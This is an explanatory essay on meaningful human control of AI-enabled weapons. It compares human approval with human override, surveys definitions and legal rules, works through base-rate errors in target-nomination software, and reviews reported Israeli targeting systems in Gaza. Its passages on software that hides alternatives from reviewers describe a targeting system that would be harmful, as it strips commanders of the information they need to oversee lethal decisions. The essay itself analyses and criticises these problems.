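# Human Approval or Human Override: Meaningful Human Control of AI-Enabled Weapons

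## Two ways of keeping a person in charge of a weapon

Armed forces use software, some of it with artificial intelligence (AI), to find and rank targets and, with some weapons, to fire at them. Commanders can keep a person in charge of such a weapon in two ways. Under *approval*, software selects a target, but the weapon does not fire until a person agrees. Under *override*, the weapon selects a target and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

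Both human approval and human override are in use today. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, classes three defences against incoming rockets and missiles as override systems: the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Software that proposes targets to military staff usually requires human approval, and journalists have reported the use of software of this general kind in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

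The debate over whether either arrangement is good enough has become a dispute about the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began circulating papers arguing that the law should require such control over individual attacks. Roughly, this means that people must have real control, not just formal control. Many governments quickly took to the phrase, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think this was partly because it is vague enough for states that disagree to share. Governments have never agreed on what it means, and scholars and campaigners propose quite different tests for it.

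An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, whether or not a person can stop it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A *decision support system* is software that helps a person decide by gathering, filtering or ranking information, or by proposing targets. Override always involves an autonomous weapon, while approval involves a decision support system and whatever weapon the person then chooses to fire.

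### One attack from start to finish

Military manuals describe an attack as one turn of a "targeting cycle", which varies slightly between armed forces. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published versions into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The phases are setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In real operations, forces move back and forth between the phases or carry out several at once.

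Take an invented case. An army's towns are under fire from rocket launchers mounted on trucks, which the enemy hides in farmland.

In phase 1, human commanders decide under both arrangements that the rocket fire has to stop. Blanchard and Bruun regard serious AI help at this stage as more of an aspiration than a reality.

The two arrangements diverge in Phase 2. Under approval, the staff feed drone video, radar tracks and radio intercepts into a decision support system. The software flags a shape under netting beside a barn as a probable launcher and puts it forward as a *nomination*, a target that software proposes for attack. A *reviewer* looks at the pictures, perhaps checks them against another source, and accepts or rejects the nomination. Under override, people decide in general terms what may be attacked, such as launchers of this type, inside this area, for the next two hours. Nobody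 considers the shape beside the barn individually. They pick a suitable weapon and load it with a target profile, a stored description that its sensors will try to match.

In phase 3, under approval, a crew fires at the object that the reviewer accepted. Under override, an operator activates the weapon, which searches the area, matches the shape beside the barn to its profile and attacks. A *supervisor* watches a screen and can act only during the *override window*, which runs from the moment the supervisor could learn of the intended *engagement* (a single use of force against a target) to the last moment anyone can stop it.

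In phase 4, people work out what they hit, often using software to compare images from before and after the strike. They may discover at this stage that the supposed launcher was a hay baler.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish an autonomous weapon, which carries out a general decision that people made earlier and selects the specific target itself, from a decision support system, which helps a person make the specific decision. They also point out that the autonomous weapon works only in phase 3, while decision support software can be used in phases 2, 3 and 4. The software may therefore shape far more of the attack, even though it never fires anything. An analyst who sees only what the software has ranked near the top has already lost some of the choice. The hardware does not always show which arrangement is in force, because some weapons, such as the American Patriot missile system, can run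 in either mode.

### If the person does nothing

Strip away the detail and one structural difference remains. If the person does nothing, approval produces no shot and override produces a shot.

A person may do nothing because they are asleep, swamped, undecided or cut off by jamming. Suppose the software selects 100 objects, of which 90 are launchers and 10 are farm machines. The person has time to look properly at 60 of them, taken at random, and always judges correctly. Among those 60, the army hits 54 launchers and spares 6 farm machines on average under either arrangement. Under approval, nobody fires at the other 40, so about 36 launchers survive to shell the towns again, and about 4 farm machines survive too. Under override, the weapon attacks all 40.

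Which outcome is worse depends on what the surviving launchers will do and on who is standing next to the farm machines. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a missed shot may kill the whole crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who are otherwise strict about human control, accept that override might be acceptable for defending sites and vehicles with people in them. The roboticist Noel Sharkey does not go even that far. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he argues that letting an attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

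Approval loses its advantage if the reviewer falls behind and clicks "approve" on the remaining 40 without looking, because the army then hits exactly what it would have hit under override. In Blanchard and Bruun's terms, an autonomous weapon's mistake leads directly to harm, whereas a decision support system's mistake does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. That extra step can prevent harm only if the person might refuse.

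### Why armed forces want each

The case for human approval starts with the volume of material from drones, satellites and intercepts, which is more than analysts can read. Software can filter it and flag the parts relevant to a given target. Militaries hope this will make human decisions better, faster and more consistent.

The case for override rests mostly on speed and communications. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the defence of North American airspace, told US senators that the armed forces had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance"; DiNapoli (2026) quotes the exchange in *The End of the Loop*. Approval also needs a working link between weapon and reviewer whenever a new target appears, and enemies jam links. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes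 operations with degraded or blocked communications as the expected use for autonomous weapons. But a supervisor needs a link too. Override can still work to some extent over a slow or patchy link, but once the link is dead the weapon carries on and nobody can stop it, so the argument from poor communications is really an argument for weapons with no supervisor.

### Loops, levels and classes

The "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing again. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human and those without. "On the loop" came into military planning later. The U.S. Air Force's 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a long-range plan for drones, forecast that by 2047 computers would run the whole cycle in micro- or nanoseconds,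 and that people would increasingly monitor decisions from "on the loop".

The labels owe much of their currency to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation wrote with a clinic at Harvard Law School to argue for a ban. It presented them as a division already in common use:

- **in the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command;
- **on the loop:** the weapon can do both under the eye of a person who can override it;
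- **out of the loop:** the weapon does both with no human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous", like a weapon with no supervisor, if its supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. People who borrow the labels tend to leave out this qualification.

DiNapoli wants the US military to give up the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop". One of his two main complaints is that which label applies depends on how one defines the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is "driving the car", but only on it if the loop is "managing speed and distance". His other complaint is that "in the loop" sets no minimum for how much the person must know or do. Both complaints seem right, and they are good reasons to ask what a person does before a shot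 instead of relying on the label.

Officials still argue in these terms. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June, the new text describes a future shift from today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official answered that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about the future and the second about the present, but the first gives humans a smaller role.

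Sharkey's scale is finer. He adapted it from research on how people supervise machines, and it has five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement.

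On Sharkey's scale, approval is level 3 and override is level 4. He calls level 1 the ideal, thinks level 2 could be acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, and rejects the rest. His level 4 includes the short deadline. When Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted his scale, they removed the deadline and described only a supervisor who can override the program's choices and abort the attack. That change may explain part of their disagreement with him over missile defences. The rest is about which uses they have in mind.

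The US Department of Defense defines its own terms in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators stop engagements before damage reaches unacceptable levels.

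The three vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Loop label | Sharkey's level | Pentagon class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | In the loop | 3 | Semi-autonomous |
| Override | On the loop | 4 | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| No person able to stop it | Out of the loop | 5 | Autonomous, without supervision |

Sharkey and the Pentagon would describe the first row differently. Sharkey would say that the program selected the launcher beside the barn and a person approved it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the software only "cued" a potential target and the operator selected it. The operator presses the same key in both accounts, but the second makes the decision sound much more human. The terms "in the loop" and "semi-autonomous" are also broader than approval, since both include weapons whose targets a person found without any software.

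The terms in the lower rows are also used inconsistently. The Pentagon's directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted when it compared the two sets of terms. The Congressional Research Service, summarising the same directive, contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones. A politician who promises to ban or build "autonomous weapons" may therefore or may not mean to include supervised weapons such as Phalanx. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on the term as a critical gap. States negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, have been working on their own definition.

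The American wording may change, because the White House ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned about a rapid revision. He asked what safeguards would apply if the revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

### Three rules for any attack

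Whatever the arrangement, an attack in war must comply with international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules often come up in arguments about these weapons.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who may look like an enemy fighter until someone looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.

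*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. Attackers must not attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Destroying an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper on the roof would break the rule, but dropping the same bomb on an ammunition depot with one civilian watchman inside might well not.

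*Precautions in attack* are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, as far as feasible. They must check that the target is what they think it is, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For example, a crew about to destroy a bridge that carries enemy supplies should wait if a civilian bus is crossing it.

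None of the three is only a matter of recognising a shape. The goats, the families and the bus are facts about the surroundings, and they can change within minutes. Under approval, a reviewer can in principle weigh these facts for this launcher beside this barn shortly before the shot. Blanchard and Bruun see the legal danger in people relying on the software instead of weighing the facts themselves. Under override, people have to do most of this weighing before they activate the weapon, for every object it might attack over the next two hours. The legal question is then whether they could foresee and control what it would do. After activation, only the supervisor has a chance to notice the bus.

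## What makes human control meaningful

### A promise to Parliament and a fire button

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was looser: a 2011 note described an unmanned aircraft that looks for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire by itself would take only a small technical step and would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the law of war.

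A government can describe nearly any weapon as under human control, because somebody always sets a few parameters before it is deployed. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 wanted Britain to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over each individual attack, and it listed minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have information about the target area, why any given object was chosen as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

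That November the group sent diplomats at the CCW a memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), with an example that both supporters and critics of the phrase have used since. In the example, a person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. The person is in the loop, since nothing happens without the press, but they add nothing to the light's signal and could be replaced with a wire. So from the first year, Article 36 objected to empty approval as well as to weapons that fire by themselves.

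Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, explained the choice of the word "meaningful" in a background paper for Article 36 (2016). His first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. His second is that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without real awareness, is not control in any substantive sense. He concludes that some control is necessary and that it must be substantial, and he uses "meaningful" to mark that threshold without specifying exactly where it lies. Moyes preferred the word to "appropriate", which he thought too tied to context, and to "effective" or "sufficient", which concern outcomes. Human Rights Watch (2018) explains more simply that governments add adjectives of this kind to stress that the control should not be illusory.

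The words "over individual attacks" matter just as much. Article 36 illustrated them with sensor-fused shells such as the German SMArt 155. A commander chooses an area and fires, and the shell's sensors search it for, say, the heat of a vehicle engine and strike the first match. Nobody chooses the specific vehicle, so the match could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Still, if the area is small and the search is short, one can expect the commander to know what else is there.

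Moyes worried about weapons that search for longer and over more ground. On his reading, the law requires a human judgement about each attack but does not limit an attack's size, and one attack may involve several shots at several objects. If an army can call a two-hour hunt for rocket launchers across a whole district "one attack", a single decision at the start covers every strike in that hunt, including any on a barn or hay baler. Moyes therefore insists that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. He places attacks at the local, tactical level but does not say where one ends and the next begins, and whether override can satisfy his formula depends largely on where that boundary lies.

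### Three accounts of control

Moyes and the researcher Heather Roff give a fuller account in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), which names four elements. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, which includes failing gracefully and letting an ordinary user find out what it is doing and why. Second, the user should have accurate information about the result they want, how the technology works and where it will operate. Third, someone should activate the weapon while that information still holds, and there should be a way to intervene in time. Fourth, people should know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do. It follows that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area for longer is under less control, because people know less about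 what it will encounter.

Roff and Moyes's account of meaningful human control is more permissive than it looks. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system to intervene, so an automatic cut-out might count. They also leave open how much of each element is enough, which they regard as a political choice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow a theory from the philosophy of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces fails the first condition if he sees an excellent reason to go out and help someone in the street but is unable to act on it. A brainwashed man fails the second because the reasons he acts on are someone else's. Santoni de Sio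 and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and the people around it as one such process, and turn the two conditions into design requirements called tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the whole arrangement responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. It depends on what would happen if the facts were different, such as whether the system would register children at the target and the attack would stop. A good record does not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that reliably told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by responding to the snow behind the wolves. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, a launcher detector that had learned to recognise camouflage netting rather than launchers might do well for months, then mistake a farmer's net-covered baler for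 a launcher.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The programmers might know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but have had too little training and overrate the weapon. Nobody has bad intentions, but no single person meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

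On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is part of why she is guilty. Meaningful control therefore does not guarantee that an attack is lawful. It also does not require anyone to make a decision close to the moment of firing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 would fail their test if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in messy surroundings, but they left open the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon might one day pass.

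Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, finds that both conditions have a gap, because the relevant reasons, once weighed, do not always favour one course of action. Proportionality looks like an example. Conscientious officers can disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, and the law sets no ratio. When the reasons do not favour one option, a system has nothing left to track and somebody simply has to choose. Kozlovski also notes that the account is deliberately vague about what counts as understanding a system. Knowing how it usually behaves might be enough, or it might take expert knowledge of its inner logic.

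In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) identify three roles for humans and argue that control is meaningful only if people fulfill all three.

A person who controls a weapon has three roles. The first is *fail-safe actor*, who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. Image-recognition software makes mistakes that no person would make, and testers have made it mistake turtles for rifles. So even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes overall than soldiers do, a person might still catch some of its mistakes. The second role is *accountability attractor*. A criminal conviction requires proof of intent or knowledge, so someone must have had enough control over the attack to be convicted if it was a crime. The third is *moral agency enactor*, which means that a being capable of moral choice decides whether people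 live or die.

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one level of human control suits every weapon. They want states to agree on rules that set the level according to what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Without such a rule, they would require one of the two strictest levels on Sharkey's scale, at which a person finds the target or picks it from a program's list. Approving a single target nominated by the program would be an exception. They would allow it for targets that people chose at the planning stage, where the operator only confirms that nothing has changed, and for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. By this standard, a reviewer who approves or rejects an attack on a suspected launcher in inhabited farmland does not have enough control, however careful the reviewer is.

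### Six questions to ask about the person

The accounts differ over how close to the attack the controlling person must be, but they overlap a good deal on what that person needs. Most of it fits into six questions:

1. Does the person have independent information? Someone who sees only the software's conclusion cannot check it, so they cannot serve as a fail-safe.
2. Do they understand the system, including the ways in which it tends to go wrong?
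3. Do they have time to think, while their information is still true?
4. Do they have the authority to refuse? Their orders must allow a "no", and saying it must not ruin their career.
5. Do they have the power to change the outcome? A supervisor may have full authority to stop an attack and a dead radio link.
6. Will they answer for it, and do they know that they will?

Most of the answers are matters of degree, and one bad answer can undermine several good ones. For example, an hour to think is useless to a reviewer whose orders forbid refusal. Here "the person" is the reviewer or the supervisor, but those who believe that control lies mainly in earlier decisions would apply the questions to the planners.

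### How an artillery officer would answer

The questions should give sensible results for a weapon with no AI in it. Suppose an officer commands a battery of howitzers, and an observer on a ridge radios that three rocket trucks are parked at the edge of a wood and gives the coordinates. The wood is twelve kilometres from the guns, and the officer cannot see it.

The officer has little independent information: a map, a list of places the army must not hit, perhaps a second report. But they can ask the observer whether anyone is living in the farmhouse nearby. They understand the system well, including how shells scatter and how tired observers misread a grid. In 2015 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted the training and testing behind such knowledge among the things that keep today's non-autonomous weapons controllable. The officer probably has a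 few minutes to decide, or much less if their own infantry is under fire. They can query the request and should refuse a plainly unlawful one. They can stop the attack until the guns fire, but not during the half-minute or so that the shells are in the air. If the attack is a crime, both the officer and the observer may have to answer for it.

These answers are incomplete, yet few people would say that such a battery is outside human control, because the observer has seen the trucks, can describe the farmhouse and can be held criminally responsible. The officer needs little independent information because another responsible person has looked at the target. If software replaces the observer and sends the same coordinates with a confidence score, the officer gives the same order, but no person has looked at the wood. Under human approval, the reviewer has to provide what the observer used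 to provide, and therefore needs more information than the artillery officer did.

The half-minute of flight shows that people can control an attack without being able to stop it right up to impact. CNAS (2016) made this point about cruise missiles, arguing that people need enough information and time to decide that an engagement is lawful, but not perfect information or real-time supervision. Not much can change in half a minute, but Israel's Harpy NG, an example from Amoroso and Tamburrini, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack. That is long enough for the enemy to park a mobile radar beside a school. The longer the gap between the judgement and the impact, the more it matters that someone can still intervene. Human Rights Watch (2025) wants people to exercise control at the time of the attack for much the same reason, and adds that the value of a kill switch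 depends on how long the operator has to use it.

In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States argued to the CCW for more autonomy by comparing an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fire on the same ground. The comparison is fair where the whole area is a lawful target, but not on farmland that contains launchers, balers and families, because there the weapon has to tell them apart.

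### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Michael Meier, speaking for the American delegation on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), complained that "meaningful human control" is subjective and therefore hard to understand (Meier (2016), *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*). Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, develops the objection in *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), a post for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy. He finds that Article 36's first paper uses the phrase in two ways, as a duty that applies to each attack and as a line between permitted and forbidden weapons.

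Later attempts to be specific do not satisfy Zamani either. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General reported that governments thought people must keep enough information, the ability to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration, the ability to change its mission or switch it off, and judgement "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". Zamani points out that the last item does not specify how much judgement is required. He also thinks the list takes too little account of differences between weapons, since nobody can call back a munition that selects its own target after launch.

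Moyes argued in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague as "meaningful" until somebody spells out the elements of control, so vagueness is no reason to prefer one of them. He seems clearly right. He and Roff meant the phrase "meaningful human control" to open a negotiation about those elements, and Brazil has defended its successor in similar terms. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks, Brazil said that the control required will vary with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission, and that delegates are responsible for making the term operational.

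The law of war already relies on open terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, which no treaty defines numerically. Context can clarify "meaningful" in the same way. Amoroso and Tamburrini give a sample rule under which, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently structured surroundings, people must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. An inspector could apply a rule like that. But governments need to agree on each such rule, and until they do, two governments can sincerely reach opposite verdicts on the same two-hour hunt for launchers. The objection that "meaningful" is vague is therefore not a reason to abandon the phrase, but it does show that more specific rules are needed.

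The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it has a substantive reason. Its 2018 paper distinguishes judgement from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement if they only press a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. Article 36's example of a person with a fire button is almost identical, so the two sides agree about the worst case.

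The American paper and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree about whether more control is better. The paper describes an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control but gets the desired outcome. This is a good reply to anyone who equates control with flying the aircraft by hand. It is a weak objection to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who could say that the system tracks the pilot's reasons very well. It is also an easy case because pilots do not want to hit the ground, whereas people still need to decide whether to bomb the shape beside the barn.

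Human Rights Watch (2020) calls "control" a stronger and broader word than "judgement". Judgement covers what a person knows and how well they think, but a supervisor can judge an attack perfectly and be unable to stop it. Someone can also have control without judgement, if they can press the fire button but don't understand the attack or think it through. There is a case for asking for both, as the CCW's draft text does. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) quotes a version that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

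Governments were still disputing such wording in 2026. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that over 70 states backed a binding standard of this kind at the March session. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The American wording would cover a careless reviewer, but it would not clearly cover a careful supervisor who sees a mistake in time and has no working link to the weapon.

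## How software picks targets for a person to approve

Software that nominates targets does an artillery observer's job for thousands of objects or people at a time. People the reviewer may never meet make most of the choices behind a nomination before the reviewer sees it.

### From raw data to a nomination

Armed forces organise targeting in different ways and keep the details secret, but the process has roughly eight steps. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes software that can help with nearly all of them.

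1. Staff collect data such as drone video, satellite pictures, phone records and intercepted messages. They choose whom and what to watch, and how old a record may be before they stop trusting it.
2. Software merges records that seem to concern the same thing. It ties a phone to a person, and the person to a house. Its designers choose how close a match has to be.
3. A program scores each object or person by resemblance to known targets. Somebody has to pick the known targets from which it learns.
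4. An officer sets a threshold, and anything that scores above it becomes a candidate.
5. The software ranks the candidates, for example by military importance, using somebody's definition of importance.
6. A screen shows the top candidates. Its designers have settled whether the reviewer also sees the raw pictures, the date of the data or the school next door.
7. The reviewer accepts or rejects each nomination.
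8. Staff pick a weapon and a time, often with more software, and a crew fires.

A mistake in an early step can look like a fact by step 7. If a fighter gives his old phone to his son, the software may keep treating the son's movements as the father's and show the reviewer a fighter at a particular address.

AI has changed step 3 in particular. Older decision support software follows fixed rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of working out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, a calculation anyone can check by hand. A machine-learning program derives its own rule from examples, and that rule may combine hundreds of features in ways nobody can put into words.

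### A good filter and a bad list

In a hypothetical case, a program scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. The resulting list holds 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other people, so about 35% of the people on it are not fighters, even though the program cleared 99% of the non-fighters.

The list is so bad because non-fighters outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, and wrongly flagging even a small share of them puts many on the list. The program's maker could still truthfully advertise that it classifies 98.8% of people correctly. A claim that a targeting program is "90% accurate" is unclear unless it specifies what the 90% is a share of.

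Now let an officer move the threshold. These figures are invented too:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list that is wrong | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14,000 | 980 | 7% | 6,000 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% | 2,000 |
| Loose | 19,000 | 29,400 | 61% | 1,000 |

Going from the middle setting to the loose one adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 other people. If a commander demands more names, most of the additional ones will be wrong, because the program has already found the easy cases. A reviewer should be far more sceptical of a name from the loose list than of one from the strict list, but reviewers see one name at a time and may not know which of the three lists it came from.

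### What the reviewer never sees

At the middle setting, the program also leaves out 2,000 fighters and 970,200 other people. A filter is meant to exclude people, but reviewers cannot approve or question cases they are never shown.

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, names the problem of software choosing which options a commander can consider before the commander has weighed any. He distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite one's own contrary evidence. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software ranks highest. In the triage trap, the software never shows the other targets, so even a very sceptical commander has nothing to compare its choice with.

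Suppose that software rates a shape beside a barn as 70% likely to be a launcher and 25% likely to be a farm machine, but displays only "probable launcher". The reviewer then has to think of the farm machine unprompted, and might have asked for another drone pass if the display had shown both figures.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system searched hotel camera feeds for a role-player. The role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system moved that camera's feed down its list. After another sensor suggested that the person had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised an uneven walk. Talbert does not present this single anecdote as proof. In this case, the analyst could find what the system had ranked lower only because the footage still existed and the other sensor had given the analyst a reason to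 look.

Human staffs also filter what reaches a general, and Talbert accepts that the failure is older than AI. But a general can ask an analyst what she left out and why. Software can provide this information only if its designers made it keep the discarded alternatives, so Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display competing explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in its results. He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it. People will approve targets if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five. He concedes that missile defence may leave no time for such measures.

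Rosa Villar takes a stricter position in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. She accepts software that only displays the information an army has gathered, because a person can still work out who or what is a lawful target. She objects to software that produces a finished target profile, because it removes the context the reviewer needs. For instance, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting depends on what he is doing at the time. Villar is right about a reviewer who gets only a name and a score, but she overstates the problem for one who can open the video, see the dates and ask for a second source.

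### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The fullest public account of such a chain comes from Gaza, and the Israeli military disputes much of it. Human Rights Watch (2024) used press reports, officials' statements and material by Israeli officers to piece together how three Israeli systems work. *Gospel* produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack, which reportedly include tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. *Lavender* scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. *Where's Daddy* tracks the phones of people the military has already marked as targets and alerts operators when a target enters a certain place, often the family home.

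Most of the technical detail on Lavender comes from a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a closely related system. The tool uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Staff give the program a set of people they already suspect and a much larger set they have not decided about. The program identifies characteristics that the suspects share, then searches for those characteristics in everyone else. Staff do not supply a set of confirmed civilians, so the program has no confirmed examples of harmless people who resemble militants. A 2021 book by the unit's commander mentions some features that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, although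 many civilians in a bombarded city also change phones or addresses repeatedly.

The claims about how officers used these systems come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. They also said that about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

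Giving all 37,000 names such a check would take one person about 206 hours, or ten officers less than three working days. At ten minutes a name, it would take almost 6,200 hours, or about eight weeks for 20 officers working eight-hour days, five days a week. That is slow, but not impossible for an army at war. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, so the army accepted the errors.

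According to the officers, the army knew roughly how many errors there would be. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. The remaining 10% is a share of the list, the same measure that comes to 35% in the invented example. On a list of 37,000, it would mean some 3,700 people. The 10% figure holds only for the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. One officer told Abraham that on days when the targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that under broader definitions the machine began naming police officers and civil defence workers.

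Checking that a target is male would catch few of these mistakes. In the invented example, even if half of the 9,800 people flagged by mistake were women and the check found them all, 4,900 men flagged by mistake would remain, making up 21% of the shortened list.

Abraham's sources also described choices made later in the process. Two said that in the first weeks the army set an advance limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior suspect. An officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. Bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

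The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It said the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

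Outsiders cannot settle this question. Fortune (2024) could not verify what the anonymous officers said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. It does suggest that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy. Human Rights Watch could not document when the army used the tools or how it combined them with other intelligence.

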